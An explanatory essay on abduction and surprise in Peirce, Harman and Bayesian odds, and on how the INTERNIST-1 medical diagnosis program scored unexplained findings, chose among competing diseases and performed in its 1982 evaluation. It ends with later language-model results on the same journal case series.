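# Abduction and surprise in early AI systems and in the later theory of uncertain reasoning

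## Abduction, the best explanation, and three uses of surprise

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. A doctor does this when she sees a rash and thinks of measles, as does a mechanic who hears a rattle and suspects the exhaust. The American scientist and logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term, and philosophers still disagree about what kind of inference it names. From the 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) built programs to diagnose diseases and faulty machines, and diagnosis is largely abduction.

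Many of these programs were expert systems, which handled a narrow task that normally takes a trained specialist, such as identifying a patient's infection. Their builders interviewed specialists, wrote down their knowledge as rules or tables, and added a general procedure for drawing conclusions from it.

The builders of these systems all had to decide how much to penalize a hypothesis that fits most of the observations but gives no reason to expect one of them. A doctor can ignore the unexpected observation, order another test or start again, but a program needs a rule written in advance.

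### One breakdown, three kinds of inference

Suppose a car will not start on a cold morning and its driver suspects a flat battery.

Deduction runs from the cause to the symptom. Cars with flat batteries do not start, and this car has a flat battery, so it will not start. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But this argument does not help a driver who already knows the symptom and wants to find the cause.

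An inductive argument would use figures, such as a breakdown service's records of fifty similar cars that would not start. Suppose forty had a flat battery and ten had an empty tank. The driver concludes that this car's battery is probably flat too, but could be wrong, because its tank may be empty instead.

If a car does not start, an abductive argument might conclude that the battery is perhaps flat, because a flat battery would explain the failure. Like an inductive conclusion, this could be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) distinguishes the two kinds of argument by their use of explanation. Inductive arguments rest only on frequencies, whereas abductive arguments depend on what would explain the evidence, though they may use frequencies too.

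Adding a premise never makes a valid deduction invalid, but new information can undermine an abductive conclusion. A driver who suspects a dead battery has good reason to drop that explanation if the headlights turn out to be bright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who ended their friendship after a terrible row and have just gone jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they made up, but it looks weaker once we learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle.

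*Abduction through Grammar, Critic, and Methodeutic* (Paavola, 2004) returns to Peirce's 1878 example of a bag of beans. The example has three sentences: all the beans from this bag are white (the rule), these beans are from this bag (the case), and these beans are white (the result). Deduction infers the result from the rule and the case. Induction infers the rule from the case and the result. Abduction, which Peirce then called "hypothesis", infers the case from the rule and the result. For example, someone finds white beans on the table, knows that the bag holds only white beans, and guesses that the beans on the table came from the bag.

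### Peirce's schema

By 1903 Peirce had a more general form. Peirce (1903), in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, wrote it in three lines, which come to this:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

The word "suspect" is important because, as Peirce wrote, an abduction asserts its conclusion "only problematically or conjecturally". Paavola shows that Peirce's early papers often present abduction as a kind of probable inference, a view Peirce later called an error. In his later writings, the conclusion of an abduction is closer to a question.

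The car example shows why the conclusion has to be this weak. The schema applies when A is "the battery is flat", "the tank is empty" or "someone stole the engine overnight", because each would make the breakdown a matter of course. If the schema gave reason to believe A, the driver would have reason to believe all three at once.

For Peirce, belief came after testing. He thought of inquiry as a sequence in which abduction suggests a hypothesis, deduction draws predictions from it, and induction checks them. The book chapter *Peirce and the Neo-Peirceans* illustrates this with a story of Peirce's own. He had landed at a seaport in a Turkish province and met a man on horseback, with four horsemen around him holding a canopy over his head. Peirce could think of nobody but the governor who would receive such an honour, so he inferred that the man was the governor. Two later commentators, Bellucci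 and Pietarinen, added the remaining steps. If governors there speak French and wear long shirts under their coats, one can test the guess by addressing the man in French and trying to see his shirt.

### Frankfurt's objection

Peirce also claimed that abduction is "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that the schema does not introduce the new idea, A, because A already appears in the second line. Anyone who reaches the conclusion must therefore have thought of A beforehand. Igor Douven sets out this objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. Peirce had said nearly the same thing himself when he wrote that nobody can conjecture A until its "entire content" is present in the premise.

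Douglas Anderson replies that A may arrive in the premise and the conclusion at the same moment, so that the premise comes first logically without coming first in time. Mohammadian, in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, thinks this reply only partly succeeds, since A could still have come from somewhere else earlier. He also cites a sharper version of the objection, due to Michael Hoffmann, which does not depend on the order of events and seems hard to answer. The schema relates A to C but does not explain how anyone comes up with A. For example, the fact that gravity would explain a falling apple does not explain how Newton thought of gravity.

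Peirce did explain where hypotheses come from, but his explanation lies outside the schema. A physicist faced with a strange result could in principle consider trillions of explanations, including the positions of the planets or a magic word spoken by the dowager empress of China. In practice, a dozen guesses at most are usually enough. Peirce attributed this to an instinct for guessing that is wrong more often than right, but not hopelessly so. *Peircean abduction* (Paavola, 2005) retells his favourite evidence for it. After a thief took his watch on a boat trip, Peirce lined up the waiters and chatted with each, but noticed nothing useful. He told himself that he must name someone anyway, and he picked the right man.

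But Peirce also held that reasoning is deliberate and self-controlled, and instinct is neither. If abduction is instinctive guessing, it is hard to see why it should count as inference. An appeal to instinct is also little help to someone programming a computer.

### Generating hypotheses and selecting them

The objection leaves two distinct tasks. Generation is coming up with candidate hypotheses, and selection is deciding which of them deserve attention, testing or belief.

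Frankfurt considered reading Peirce's abduction as a way of selecting hypotheses worth investigating. He rejected this reading because infinitely many hypotheses may account for a given fact, and abduction would select them all. Douven replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that making a fact "a matter of course" might mean explaining it satisfactorily, which is much harder than implying it, so perhaps only a handful of hypotheses would qualify. He leaves it to Peirce scholars to say whether Peirce meant that.

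Other readers think Peirce selected hypotheses largely by how easy they were to test. Mohammadian gives the example of the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who in 1964 and 1965 picked up a faint noise from parts of the sky that should have been silent. New York City was a possible source, and they could check it by turning the antenna towards the city. Pigeons had nested in the antenna, so they removed the birds and cleaned up the droppings. A recent atomic test was a third possibility, but ruling it out took a long period of observation. The noise turned out to be radiation left over from the Big Bang. On this reading, it made sense to try New York first because the test was easy, even though that was no sign that the hypothesis was true. Mohammadian thinks Peirce's abduction includes both generating hypotheses by instinct and ranking them by rules. An article in the Commens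 Encyclopedia (2000), a reference work on Peirce, also counts both as parts of abduction.

If a diagnostic program works from a fixed list of diseases, its builders did most of the generating of hypotheses when they wrote the list. The program only retrieves entries and chooses among them. If it ranks the right disease too low, better scoring might fix the problem, but scoring can't help if the disease is missing from the list.

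### Harman and the best explanation

Most philosophers who write about abduction today mean selecting a hypothesis, in a stronger sense than Peirce had in mind. They call it "inference to the best explanation", a phrase from a 1965 paper by Gilbert Harman. One accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* quotes Harman as saying that his term corresponds "approximately" to what others had called abduction, but the differences are large. In Peirce's schema, one considers a single hypothesis and concludes only that there is reason to suspect it is true, whereas in Harman's inference one compares several and concludes that the best one is true. Douven notes that Peirce's writings on abduction never mention a best explanation.

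In Harman's version, rival hypotheses matter from the start, because several will usually fit the evidence and a person has to be able to reject all but one before the inference is warranted. The paper has only two sentences on how to tell which hypothesis is better, both reproduced in the chapter *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*. Harman supposed that the choice would depend on which hypothesis is simpler or more plausible, which explains more, which is less ad hoc, "and so forth". He did not define these criteria or say how to weigh them against each other, as a programmer would have to do. The omission was reasonable in a paper whose aim was to show that ordinary induction is a special case of inference to the best explanation. For example, someone who has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour may infer that all elephants are grey, and Harman argues that this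 inference is warranted when it best explains those observations.

A well-known objection to the rule is that if nobody has thought of the true explanation, the rule leads us to accept what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". One could add "none of the above" to the list of hypotheses so that something on it must be true. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that entry makes no definite predictions, so it is hard to say how well it explains anything. Other repairs weaken the rule. Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton would accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough, though there is no settled test for that. Theo Kuipers would conclude only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than the others on the list.

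Harman later raised a different difficulty in *Competition for Evidential Support*. To pick the best of the competing hypotheses, one has to know which hypotheses compete, and he called this an unsolved problem. Hypotheses can compete without contradicting each other. A car can have both a flat battery and an empty tank, but once the driver has found the flat battery, most of the reason to suspect an empty tank is gone. Such cases are common in medicine, because patients can have two diseases at once.

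### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Neither Peirce nor Harman attached numbers to any of this. Probability theory offers a way to do it, and the basic tool is Bayes' theorem.

The prior probability of a hypothesis is its probability before one takes the evidence into account, and the posterior probability is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. For a hypothesis A and evidence E, with the bar read as "given", the theorem is:

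> P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

The term P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, is often hard to work out. But if one writes the same equation for a rival hypothesis B and divides the first equation by the second, P(E) cancels:

> P(A | E) / P(B | E) = ( P(A) / P(B) ) × ( P(E | A) / P(E | B) )

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

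In the car example, A is the flat battery and B is the empty tank. The breakdown service's figures of forty and ten give prior odds of 4 to 1 for the battery. The driver tries the headlights and they are bright. Suppose the headlights are bright in 5 of 100 cases of a flat battery and 90 of 100 cases of an empty tank. In those 5 cases, the battery has enough charge left for the lamps but not for the starter motor. The likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.90, or 1/18. The posterior odds are 4 × 1/18, or 2/9, so the empty tank is now 4.5 times as probable as the flat battery. If exactly one of the two must be the cause, the probability of a flat battery has dropped from 80% to about 18%.

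The breakdown alone does not favor either hypothesis. A car with a flat battery will almost certainly not start, and neither will a car with an empty tank, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. This explains the earlier objection that Peirce's schema allows both hypotheses.

But without P(E), the odds only compare A with B, which is the bad lot problem again. If the real cause is a broken starter motor, the calculation still gives 2/9, and the driver can't tell from that number that both A and B are wrong.

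Bayes' theorem has no term for explanation. Lipton thought explanation should enter through the inputs, with people using their sense of what explains what to set priors and likelihoods when they lack better information. Doctors may well do this when a programmer asks them for probabilities.

### Three uses of surprise

The important part of "surprise" in Peirce's schema is the relation between an observation and what someone, or some hypothesis, gave reason to expect. A program can use that relation in diagnosis without having feelings. Writers on abduction have put it to three different uses, which are easy to confuse.

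**Surprise as a trigger.** A surprise can start the search for an explanation, as Peirce describes in *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), transcribed from his lecture manuscript on FromThePage. He says we always come to a new event with expectations. An event that meets them strengthens our habits of thought but teaches us nothing new. An unexpected event upsets those habits, and we feel the need for an idea that connects it to the rest of our experience. Abduction is how we form that idea.

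Some philosophers treat surprise as essential to abduction. Jaime Nubiola's *Abduction or the Logic of Surprise* (2005) makes it the key to Peirce's whole account, and Adolfas Mackonis has argued that neither abduction nor inference to the best explanation is possible without a surprising fact. That seems too strong. *Peirce and the Neo-Peirceans* gives the example of the psychologist Edward Tolman, who explained the behaviour of rats in mazes by supposing that they carry a mental map. After one result in a six-unit maze, a similar result in a fourteen-unit maze probably did not surprise him, but he still took the map to explain it. Doctors, too, often look for the cause of an unsurprising symptom, such as a cough in January.

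**Surprise as counter-evidence.** An observation may count against a hypothesis if it would be surprising were the hypothesis true. Bright headlights are ordinary, for example, but they would be surprising if the car's battery were flat. A low probability alone does not refute a hypothesis, however, because every rival may make the observation even less probable. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the observation changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give it.

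A finding is an observed fact given to a diagnostic program, such as a symptom or a test result. A finding is unexplained if the hypothesis under consideration does not account for it. A failed prediction is something the hypothesis leads one to expect that turns out to be absent or different. If the driver notices a crack in the windscreen, the flat battery does not explain it, but a flat battery gave no reason to expect an intact windscreen. Bright headlights are a more serious problem for the hypothesis, because a flat battery should have made them dim. The flat battery barely changes the probability of a crack, but it makes bright headlights much less likely. If the empty tank has no bearing on windscreens either, the crack should not change the odds between the two hypotheses.

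Even a failed prediction does not show by itself what went wrong. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was departing from the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. Their calculation also assumed that there were only the seven known planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently dropped that assumption and kept Newton's theory, and astronomers soon found Neptune. A program's diagnosis likewise depends on everything its builders wrote into it, so when a prediction fails, the mistake may be in what they wrote.

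**Surprise as a measure of explanation.** An explanation can also be judged by how much surprise it removes. In *Pragmatism — the Logic of Abduction*, also from 1903, Peirce says the purpose of an explanatory hypothesis is to lead, through experiment, to "the avoidance of all surprise". He was thinking of future surprises, which a person with well-tested expectations would no longer meet. Later theorists made the idea more exact by comparing the probability of an observation with and without the hypothesis. If a car fails to start on one morning in 200, the failure has a probability of 0.005 before anyone offers an explanation. Given a flat battery, the probability is close to 1, so almost all the surprise is gone.

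The stolen engine does just as well by that comparison, though. It also raises the probability from 0.005 to nearly 1, and the rarity of engine theft does not affect the comparison. A measure of this kind scores explanations on the assumption that they are true. Whether a high score is also evidence of truth is a separate dispute.

One observation can serve in more than one of these ways. The bright headlights count against a flat battery. They may also lead the driver to look for a hypothesis that was not on the list, such as a broken starter motor, which would make both the engine's failure to start and the bright headlights unsurprising.

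## INTERNIST-1 and the penalty for unexplained findings

In 1973 Harry Pople, a computer scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, published a procedure for abduction that a computer could run, with medical diagnosis as its example. Most AI reasoning programs of the time worked by deduction. Pople argued in *On the Mechanization of Abductive Logic* that deduction alone was inadequate for many kinds of problem, and he turned to Peirce's idea of abduction to supplement it. At least one earlier program had generated every possible hypothesis, but Pople wanted to generate only those with a reasonable chance of being right.

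### Where the searches meet

A deductive program often works backward. To prove a statement, it finds a rule that has the statement as its conclusion, then tries to prove the rule's conditions in the same way until it reaches known facts. An ordinary deductive program fails when it reaches a condition that no fact or rule can establish. Pople's program instead kept the condition as a possible hypothesis, because the observation it was trying to prove would follow if the condition were true.

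That alone would produce too many hypotheses. So the program considered a hypothesis only if searches from two or more observations reached it, and it preferred hypotheses that accounted for more of the observations. Pople described this as his version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis.

His example uses five pieces of medical knowledge:

- An inflammatory process in any organ can cause chills.
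- A disease process in an organ can cause pain in the region where that organ lies.
- An abscess is inflammatory.
- The liver lies in the right upper quadrant of the abdomen.
- A disease process in the liver can cause jaundice, a yellowing of the skin.

A patient has chills and a pain in the right upper quadrant. The program then goes through these steps:

1. Working back from the chills, it needs some process in some organ, and the process must be inflammatory.
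2. Working back from the pain, it needs some process in some organ, and the organ must lie in the right upper quadrant.
3. Both searches need a process in an organ, and neither can prove that there is one. The program merges the two and supposes that a single process in a single organ is behind both symptoms.
4. The remaining conditions fill in the blanks. The only inflammatory process it knows of is an abscess, and the only organ it knows of in that region is the liver. The hypothesis is a liver abscess.
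5. From the last piece of knowledge, it predicts jaundice, which a doctor can check.

Neither symptom would have been enough. The chills suggest an abscess but no organ, and the pain suggests the liver but no disease.

The doctor's findings are added to the other observations and may lead to a new hypothesis. But the rules only state what *can* cause what. If the patient is not jaundiced, a liver abscess is somewhat less likely, but the procedure cannot measure how much less. It also gives every observation equal weight, so a headache counts as much as a massively enlarged spleen.

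Pople's medical partner was Jack Myers, who had chaired Pittsburgh's department of medicine until 1970. Myers had noticed that busy doctors often failed to think of an unusual disease even when they knew the facts needed to diagnose it. As Myers recalled in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, he knew nothing about computer science and Pople knew nothing about medicine, so he talked Pople through dozens of published cases, explaining every small step. Some colleagues nicknamed the project "Jack in the box".

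Their first program contained a great deal of anatomy and physiology. It was very slow and often got stuck in loops. *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* (Pople, 1982) explains why it was slow. In a detailed network of causes, a disease may be a dozen links away from the symptoms it produces, and the number of paths to search grows exponentially with the distance. In 1972 the two men simplified the design to create INTERNIST-1, which connected most findings directly to diseases and left out the steps in between.

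### Three numbers and four lists

INTERNIST-1 covered the whole of internal medicine, while most other diagnostic programs dealt with a single problem such as abdominal pain. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a program with over 500 diseases and about 3,550 possible findings, the product of fifteen person-years of work. Each disease had a profile, a list of the findings that doctors had reported in patients with it.

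Each finding in a disease's profile had two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding should make a doctor suspect the disease as its cause. A 0 meant the finding was too common to suggest anything, and a 5 meant it occurred only in this disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, measured how often patients with the disease had the finding, from rarely to essentially always.

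A third number, the import, depended only on the finding and not on the disease. It ran from 1 to 5 and measured how important it was to explain the finding in any patient. Loss of appetite had an import of 1, and a massively enlarged spleen had an import of 5. The team set all three numbers by judgement after reading the literature and consulting specialists, because real statistics mostly did not exist.

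The program converted the numbers to points on scales that rose steeply:

| Number | Evoking strength: points gained if the disease explains the finding | Frequency: points lost if the finding is absent | Import: points lost if the finding is unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 40 |

Fever in alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, shows why evoking strength and frequency have to be separate. The fever has an evoking strength of 0, because many diseases cause fever, but a frequency of 4. Its presence therefore adds only 1 point to the score for alcoholic hepatitis, while a normal temperature subtracts 15.

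When the user typed in a patient's findings, the program retrieved every disease that could explain at least one of them. For each of these diseases it kept four lists:

- findings that the patient has and the disease explains;
- findings that the disease's profile includes but the patient is known not to have;
- findings that the patient has but the disease does not explain;
- findings in the profile about which the program has no information yet.

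The fourth list supplied questions to ask. The other three supplied the score:

> score = points for explained findings − points for absent findings − points for unexplained findings + any bonus for a link to a disease already diagnosed

So INTERNIST-1 kept failed predictions apart from unexplained findings and charged for them on different scales. Pople's 1973 procedure had not charged for either.

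### How import changes the winner

Suppose a patient has findings A, B and C. Disease X gains 20 points for explaining A and 10 for explaining B. It loses 15 points because the patient lacks a finding that most patients with X have. It loses another 40 because it does not explain C, which has an import of 5. The total for X is 20 + 10 − 15 − 40, or −25.

Disease Y explains all three findings weakly and gets 4 points for each, a total of 12. Y leads by 37 points, even though an evoking strength worth 4 points means that Y is a rare or unusual cause of each finding.

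If C has an import of 1, X loses only 2 points for it, scores 20 + 10 − 15 − 2 = 13, and leads Y by one point. With an import of 2, X would score 9 and Y would lead again. The team's judgement of how much C matters can therefore change which disease ranks first, even though the patient and the two diseases are the same.

The penalty is the same for every disease that does not explain C. If Y did not explain C either, both diseases would lose 40 points and the gap between them would not change. This agrees with the odds form of Bayes' theorem, in which a cracked windscreen does not change the odds between a flat battery and an empty tank.

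But when only one of the diseases explains C, Bayes' theorem needs the probability that a patient with X would have C for some unrelated reason. Import is a rough substitute for this probability. Findings with an import of 1 are common in healthy people, so it is not very surprising if a patient with X has one. Findings at the top of the scale are ones that a doctor must not leave unexplained, partly because they are rare and partly because they are medically serious, though a serious finding is not always improbable.

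Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, thought the scores looked "somewhat like log odds". Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' theorem into addition, so adding the scores is similar to applying the theorem. The resemblance is loose, however. Pople compared frequency to a likelihood but evoking strength to a posterior probability, because evoking strength tends to be higher for common diseases. Adding ten evoking strengths therefore counts how common a disease is ten times.

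### Deciding which diseases compete

Harman regarded the question of which hypotheses compete with each other as unsolved. INTERNIST-1 needed a way to decide this because a patient may have several diseases, and a higher score for a skin disease is no reason to reject a heart disease.

Under its rule, two diseases compete if every finding that one leaves unexplained is also left unexplained by the other. X leaves C unexplained and Y leaves nothing unexplained, so X and Y compete. A disease Z that explains C but not A or B does not compete with X, because X leaves C unexplained and Z leaves A and B, and neither set contains the other. The patient may have both X and Z.

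Miller and colleagues called this rule "remarkably powerful yet simple". They had first tried a fixed classification of diseases by organ, but many diseases belong under more than one organ. Glandular fever, for example, infects the liver and the lymph nodes. The rule instead builds a new group of competing diagnoses for each patient. It can still go wrong when a patient has two diseases that explain the same findings.

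The program took the highest-scoring disease and its competitors as the current problem. If the top disease had no competitors, the program accepted it as the diagnosis at once. Otherwise, the top disease had to lead its nearest competitor by at least 90 points. The team chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that occurs in only one disease.

If the lead was too small, the program asked for more information in one of three ways:

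- With the nearest competitor 46 to 89 points behind, it pursued the leader by asking about findings with a high evoking strength for it.
- With five or more diseases within 45 points of the top score, it tried to rule some out by asking about findings that are very frequent in them. A "no" to such a question is expensive for the disease.
- With two to four diseases within 45 points, it asked whatever would drive their scores furthest apart.

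X and Y are 37 points apart, so the program would use the third method. It asked all the useful questions about the patient's history and physical examination before asking for laboratory tests, and it left expensive or dangerous tests until last.

After the program concluded that a patient had a disease, it removed the findings that the disease explained and started again on the rest. It also gave a bonus to diseases with a known link to the one it had just concluded. The bonus was 20 points times the frequency of the link. For example, alcoholic hepatitis can cause hepatic encephalopathy, in which liver failure disturbs the brain. That link had a frequency of 2, so concluding alcoholic hepatitis added 40 points to hepatic encephalopathy.

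The program stopped when every remaining finding had an import of 2 or less. In the example of X and Y, C's import therefore also determines whether the program looks for a cause of C after confirming X. If C has an import of 1 and further questions confirm X, the program stops without explaining C. If C has an import of 5 and further questions confirm Y, the program removes A, B and C together, and C can no longer lead it to Z. In either case, a patient who has both X and Z gets the wrong diagnosis. The program would reach the right answer only if it confirmed X despite the 40-point penalty, because C would then remain as an important finding that needed a cause.

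Temporarily ignoring a finding worked better in a published sample case. The patient was a woman over 55 with fifty findings, including jaundice, an enlarged liver, a flapping tremor of the hands, chest pain and thickened joints. The program set aside the tremor, chest pain and thickened joints because its leading disease did not explain them. It compared two liver diseases, chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis, and diagnosed the hepatitis after the user answered "no" to questions about fatty deposits in the skin and abnormal red blood cells. It next diagnosed the fluid in her abdomen. Then it returned to the tremor and her raised blood ammonia and diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, helped by a bonus from the hepatitis diagnosis.

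### Relative scores and absolute scores

INTERNIST-1 chose between competing diseases only by the gap between their scores, so a disease with a negative score could win. This is useful in practice because real patients often have stray findings that belong to no disease on the list, and often lack findings expected from the textbook. Both lower the correct disease's score, but they frequently lower its competitors' scores as well.

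Pople cites a test of this by a researcher named Sherman, who ran two methods on the same 35 cases of birth defects with the same medical knowledge. One method was modelled on INTERNIST-1 and the other on the Present Illness Program, a system from MIT and Tufts that accepted any disease whose score passed a fixed threshold. The INTERNIST-1 method found the right syndrome in 34 cases and reached no conclusion in the other. The threshold method named the right syndrome in 30 cases, no syndrome in four, and a wrong one in two, including one case where it named both a right and a wrong one. The differences were not statistically significant, but the individual errors fit the explanation. In three of the four cases where the threshold method found nothing, stray or missing findings had kept the right syndrome below the threshold, though it scored well above its rivals.

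The disadvantage is the bad lot problem. A poor hypothesis wins if its competitors are worse, and wins immediately if it has none. Pople admitted that the program had no way to check whether it was working on the right group of diseases. In practice it usually regrouped the diseases often enough to reach a sensible grouping eventually, but its logic did not guarantee this.

### The 1982 evaluation

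The team tested INTERNIST-1 on cases from the "Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital", a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case comes from a clinicopathological conference, a teaching exercise in which an expert (the discussant) receives a description of a difficult case and argues for a diagnosis in front of colleagues. A pathologist then reveals the correct diagnosis.

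Miller and colleagues chose cases from 1969 because they had not run any from that year during development. They went through the first 42 and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all already in the program's knowledge base. These 19 cases had 43 major diagnoses. The team gave the program only what each discussant had known, then compared its answers with those of the discussants and the hospital's clinicians.

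A diagnosis could be definitive or tentative. A tentative diagnosis was an unresolved list of diseases, and it counted as correct only if the right disease was at the top.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Major diagnoses missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong, definitive | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

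The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, or 58%, while the clinicians found 65% and the discussants 81%. The program named 11 wrong diseases, and each group of doctors named 13. In four of the program's five wrong definitive diagnoses, the discussant had also been wrong. The program was right seven times where the clinicians or the discussant had failed.

These results are impressive for a program that does little more than add and subtract points, but the selection of cases helped it a lot. The team estimated that the knowledge base covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. At 75%, a patient with three major diseases has a 42% chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of having all three covered. Most such patients would therefore have at least one disease that the program could not diagnose, and the evaluation left those patients out. Miller and colleagues were open about this. They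 wanted to find the program's strengths and weaknesses, and they concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use.

### Why it failed

The most common serious error, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. When INTERNIST-1 settled on a disease, it treated every finding in that disease's profile as explained. But the profiles mixed the effects of a disease with factors that make it more likely. In one case the patient had hepatic encephalopathy and low blood potassium. Low potassium can help bring on hepatic encephalopathy, so it was in the profile, and the program marked it as explained. It should have searched for the cause of the low potassium.

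Pople gives a similar example. High pressure in the veins around the liver can lead to vomiting of blood, but only if it first causes swollen veins in the gullet. The profile listed both findings but not the connection between them, so the program could attribute vomited blood to the high pressure in a patient who had no swollen veins.

A penalty for unexplained findings cannot correct errors of this kind, because the program already counts every finding as explained. The penalty works only if the criterion for "explained" is a good one, and INTERNIST-1 required only that the finding be on a list.

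Another fault was counting the same evidence more than once. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice is worth 4 points, dark urine 4 and bilirubin in the urine 10. Bilirubin is a yellow pigment that a damaged liver fails to clear, and it causes all three findings. One abnormality can therefore add 18 points to the disease's score, while a disease that explains none of the three incurs three penalties. Under Bayes' theorem, one may multiply the likelihood ratios of several findings only if the findings are independent given each hypothesis. Miller and colleagues reported that the double counting gave too much weight to the most common explanation.

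The program also could not withdraw a conclusion. It kept a diagnosis, and every attribution that depended on it, even if contradictory evidence arrived later. This is strange for an abductive program, and it made the attribution errors worse, because the program never reconsidered a finding it had credited to the wrong disease.

Other failures came from what the team had left out. The program had no representation of time and little of anatomy or severity. In one case, it could not determine whether the liver or the pancreas was pressing on a patient's stomach, and it diagnosed liver cancer when the patient had pancreatitis.

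Myers pointed out that if the team forgot to list a finding in a disease's profile, the program treated the finding as unexplained and penalized the disease for it. A large penalty for unexplained findings therefore makes sense only if the profiles list nearly everything each disease explains.

Myers found the opposite bias in diseases that affect the whole body. Their profiles were so long that these diseases could explain almost anything. The team therefore divided them into parts. Lupus of the kidney, for example, then competed with other kidney diseases, and a special link connected it to lupus in general.

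### CADUCEUS

Pople planned to remedy this with a successor called CADUCEUS, which would restore much of the physiology that he and Myers had removed in 1972 and add a way to control the search.

He wanted to combine two kinds of knowledge. One was a causal network, with intermediate states between diseases and findings. Jaundice, for instance, comes from an excess of either of two types of bilirubin in the blood, and a routine blood test can tell which. Each type has its own possible causes, so the program could work towards the disease in small steps. It would let a disease explain a finding only after confirming the state that connects them, so high pressure in the veins would explain vomited blood only if the patient had swollen veins in the gullet. An intermediate state for abnormal bilirubin would also account for the three overlapping findings, so the program could count the abnormality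 once.

The other was a classification of diseases in which a disease could appear under several headings. Suppose a patient is jaundiced and pale. In the causal network, the chains leading back from the two findings meet at several diseases, but some of the meeting points are five links away even in Pople's simplified diagram. The classification is quicker to use. An enlarged liver shows that the liver or bile system is involved, and a hard, finely nodular edge points to scarring, which suggests cirrhosis. But the classification cannot show how cirrhosis made this patient pale, and Pople counted nine possible routes in his causal diagram. The program would use the classification to find a promising hypothesis quickly, then use the causal network to check whether that hypothesis explained the findings.

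He was trying to solve a general problem. A program needs detailed causal knowledge to test an explanation, but if it has to process all the detail from the start, it may never find a single disease that would explain all the findings.

Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, reported that causal programs were too slow to be practical if they explored every case in full, and that no program could yet serve as a reliable consultant across a wide range of medical problems. They thought INTERNIST-1's database might be more useful than its diagnoses, as a reference work that gave numbers where textbooks wrote "frequently" or "uncommonly". According to Kulikowski (2019), in *Beginnings of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (AIM)*, INTERNIST-1 eventually became a reference system, QMR (Quick Medical Reference). Other researchers later rebuilt its knowledge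 base as a Bayesian network, and others replaced the one-disease-at-a-time method with a search for the smallest set of diseases that covers all the findings.

### Language models on the same series of cases

Researchers still use the journal's case records to test diagnostic programs. Most of these programs are now large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and need no hand-written disease profiles.

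In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran 21 versions of eight models on 61 of the journal's cases, twenty times each. On its own, OpenAI's GPT-5 included the correct final diagnosis in its list in 75.5% of runs without extended reasoning and in up to 82.5% with it. It ranked the correct diagnosis first in 43.9% of runs at the minimal setting and 58.0% with a little more reasoning, but reasoning beyond that helped little.

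*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) used 377 cases from 2015 to 2025 and revealed each one in stages. After the first stage, OpenAI's o3 model included the correct diagnosis in its list of ten in 27% of cases, and the older GPT-4o did so in 24%. By the fifth stage, o3 had gained 28 percentage points and GPT-4o 15.

The same team built CaBot, a system that writes full, expert-style case discussions. Five physicians read pairs of discussions, one by CaBot and one by the journal's discussant, without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials and rated CaBot higher in the 22 cases they scored for quality. On 8 October 2025 the journal published one of CaBot's diagnoses beside an expert's. According to Harvard Medical School, it was the first AI-generated diagnosis the journal had printed.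 In a separate comparison on more than 300 of the journal's cases, Google's AMIE model listed the correct diagnosis more often than unassisted physicians did. NEJM Clinician notes that AMIE was given only the history of the illness, while the physicians also had test results.

GPT-5's 58.0% happens to match INTERNIST-1's 58%, but the two figures measure different things. INTERNIST-1 had to find every major disease, on average more than two per case, whereas GPT-5 had to find one final diagnosis. But INTERNIST-1 faced only cases whose diseases were in its knowledge base, and a person had translated each case into its fixed vocabulary. The language models read ordinary prose and could name any disease. They may also have seen some of the published answers in training, although Buckley and colleagues found similar performance on cases too recent for that. These models date from 2025 or earlier,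 so their figures probably understate what the best current models can do.

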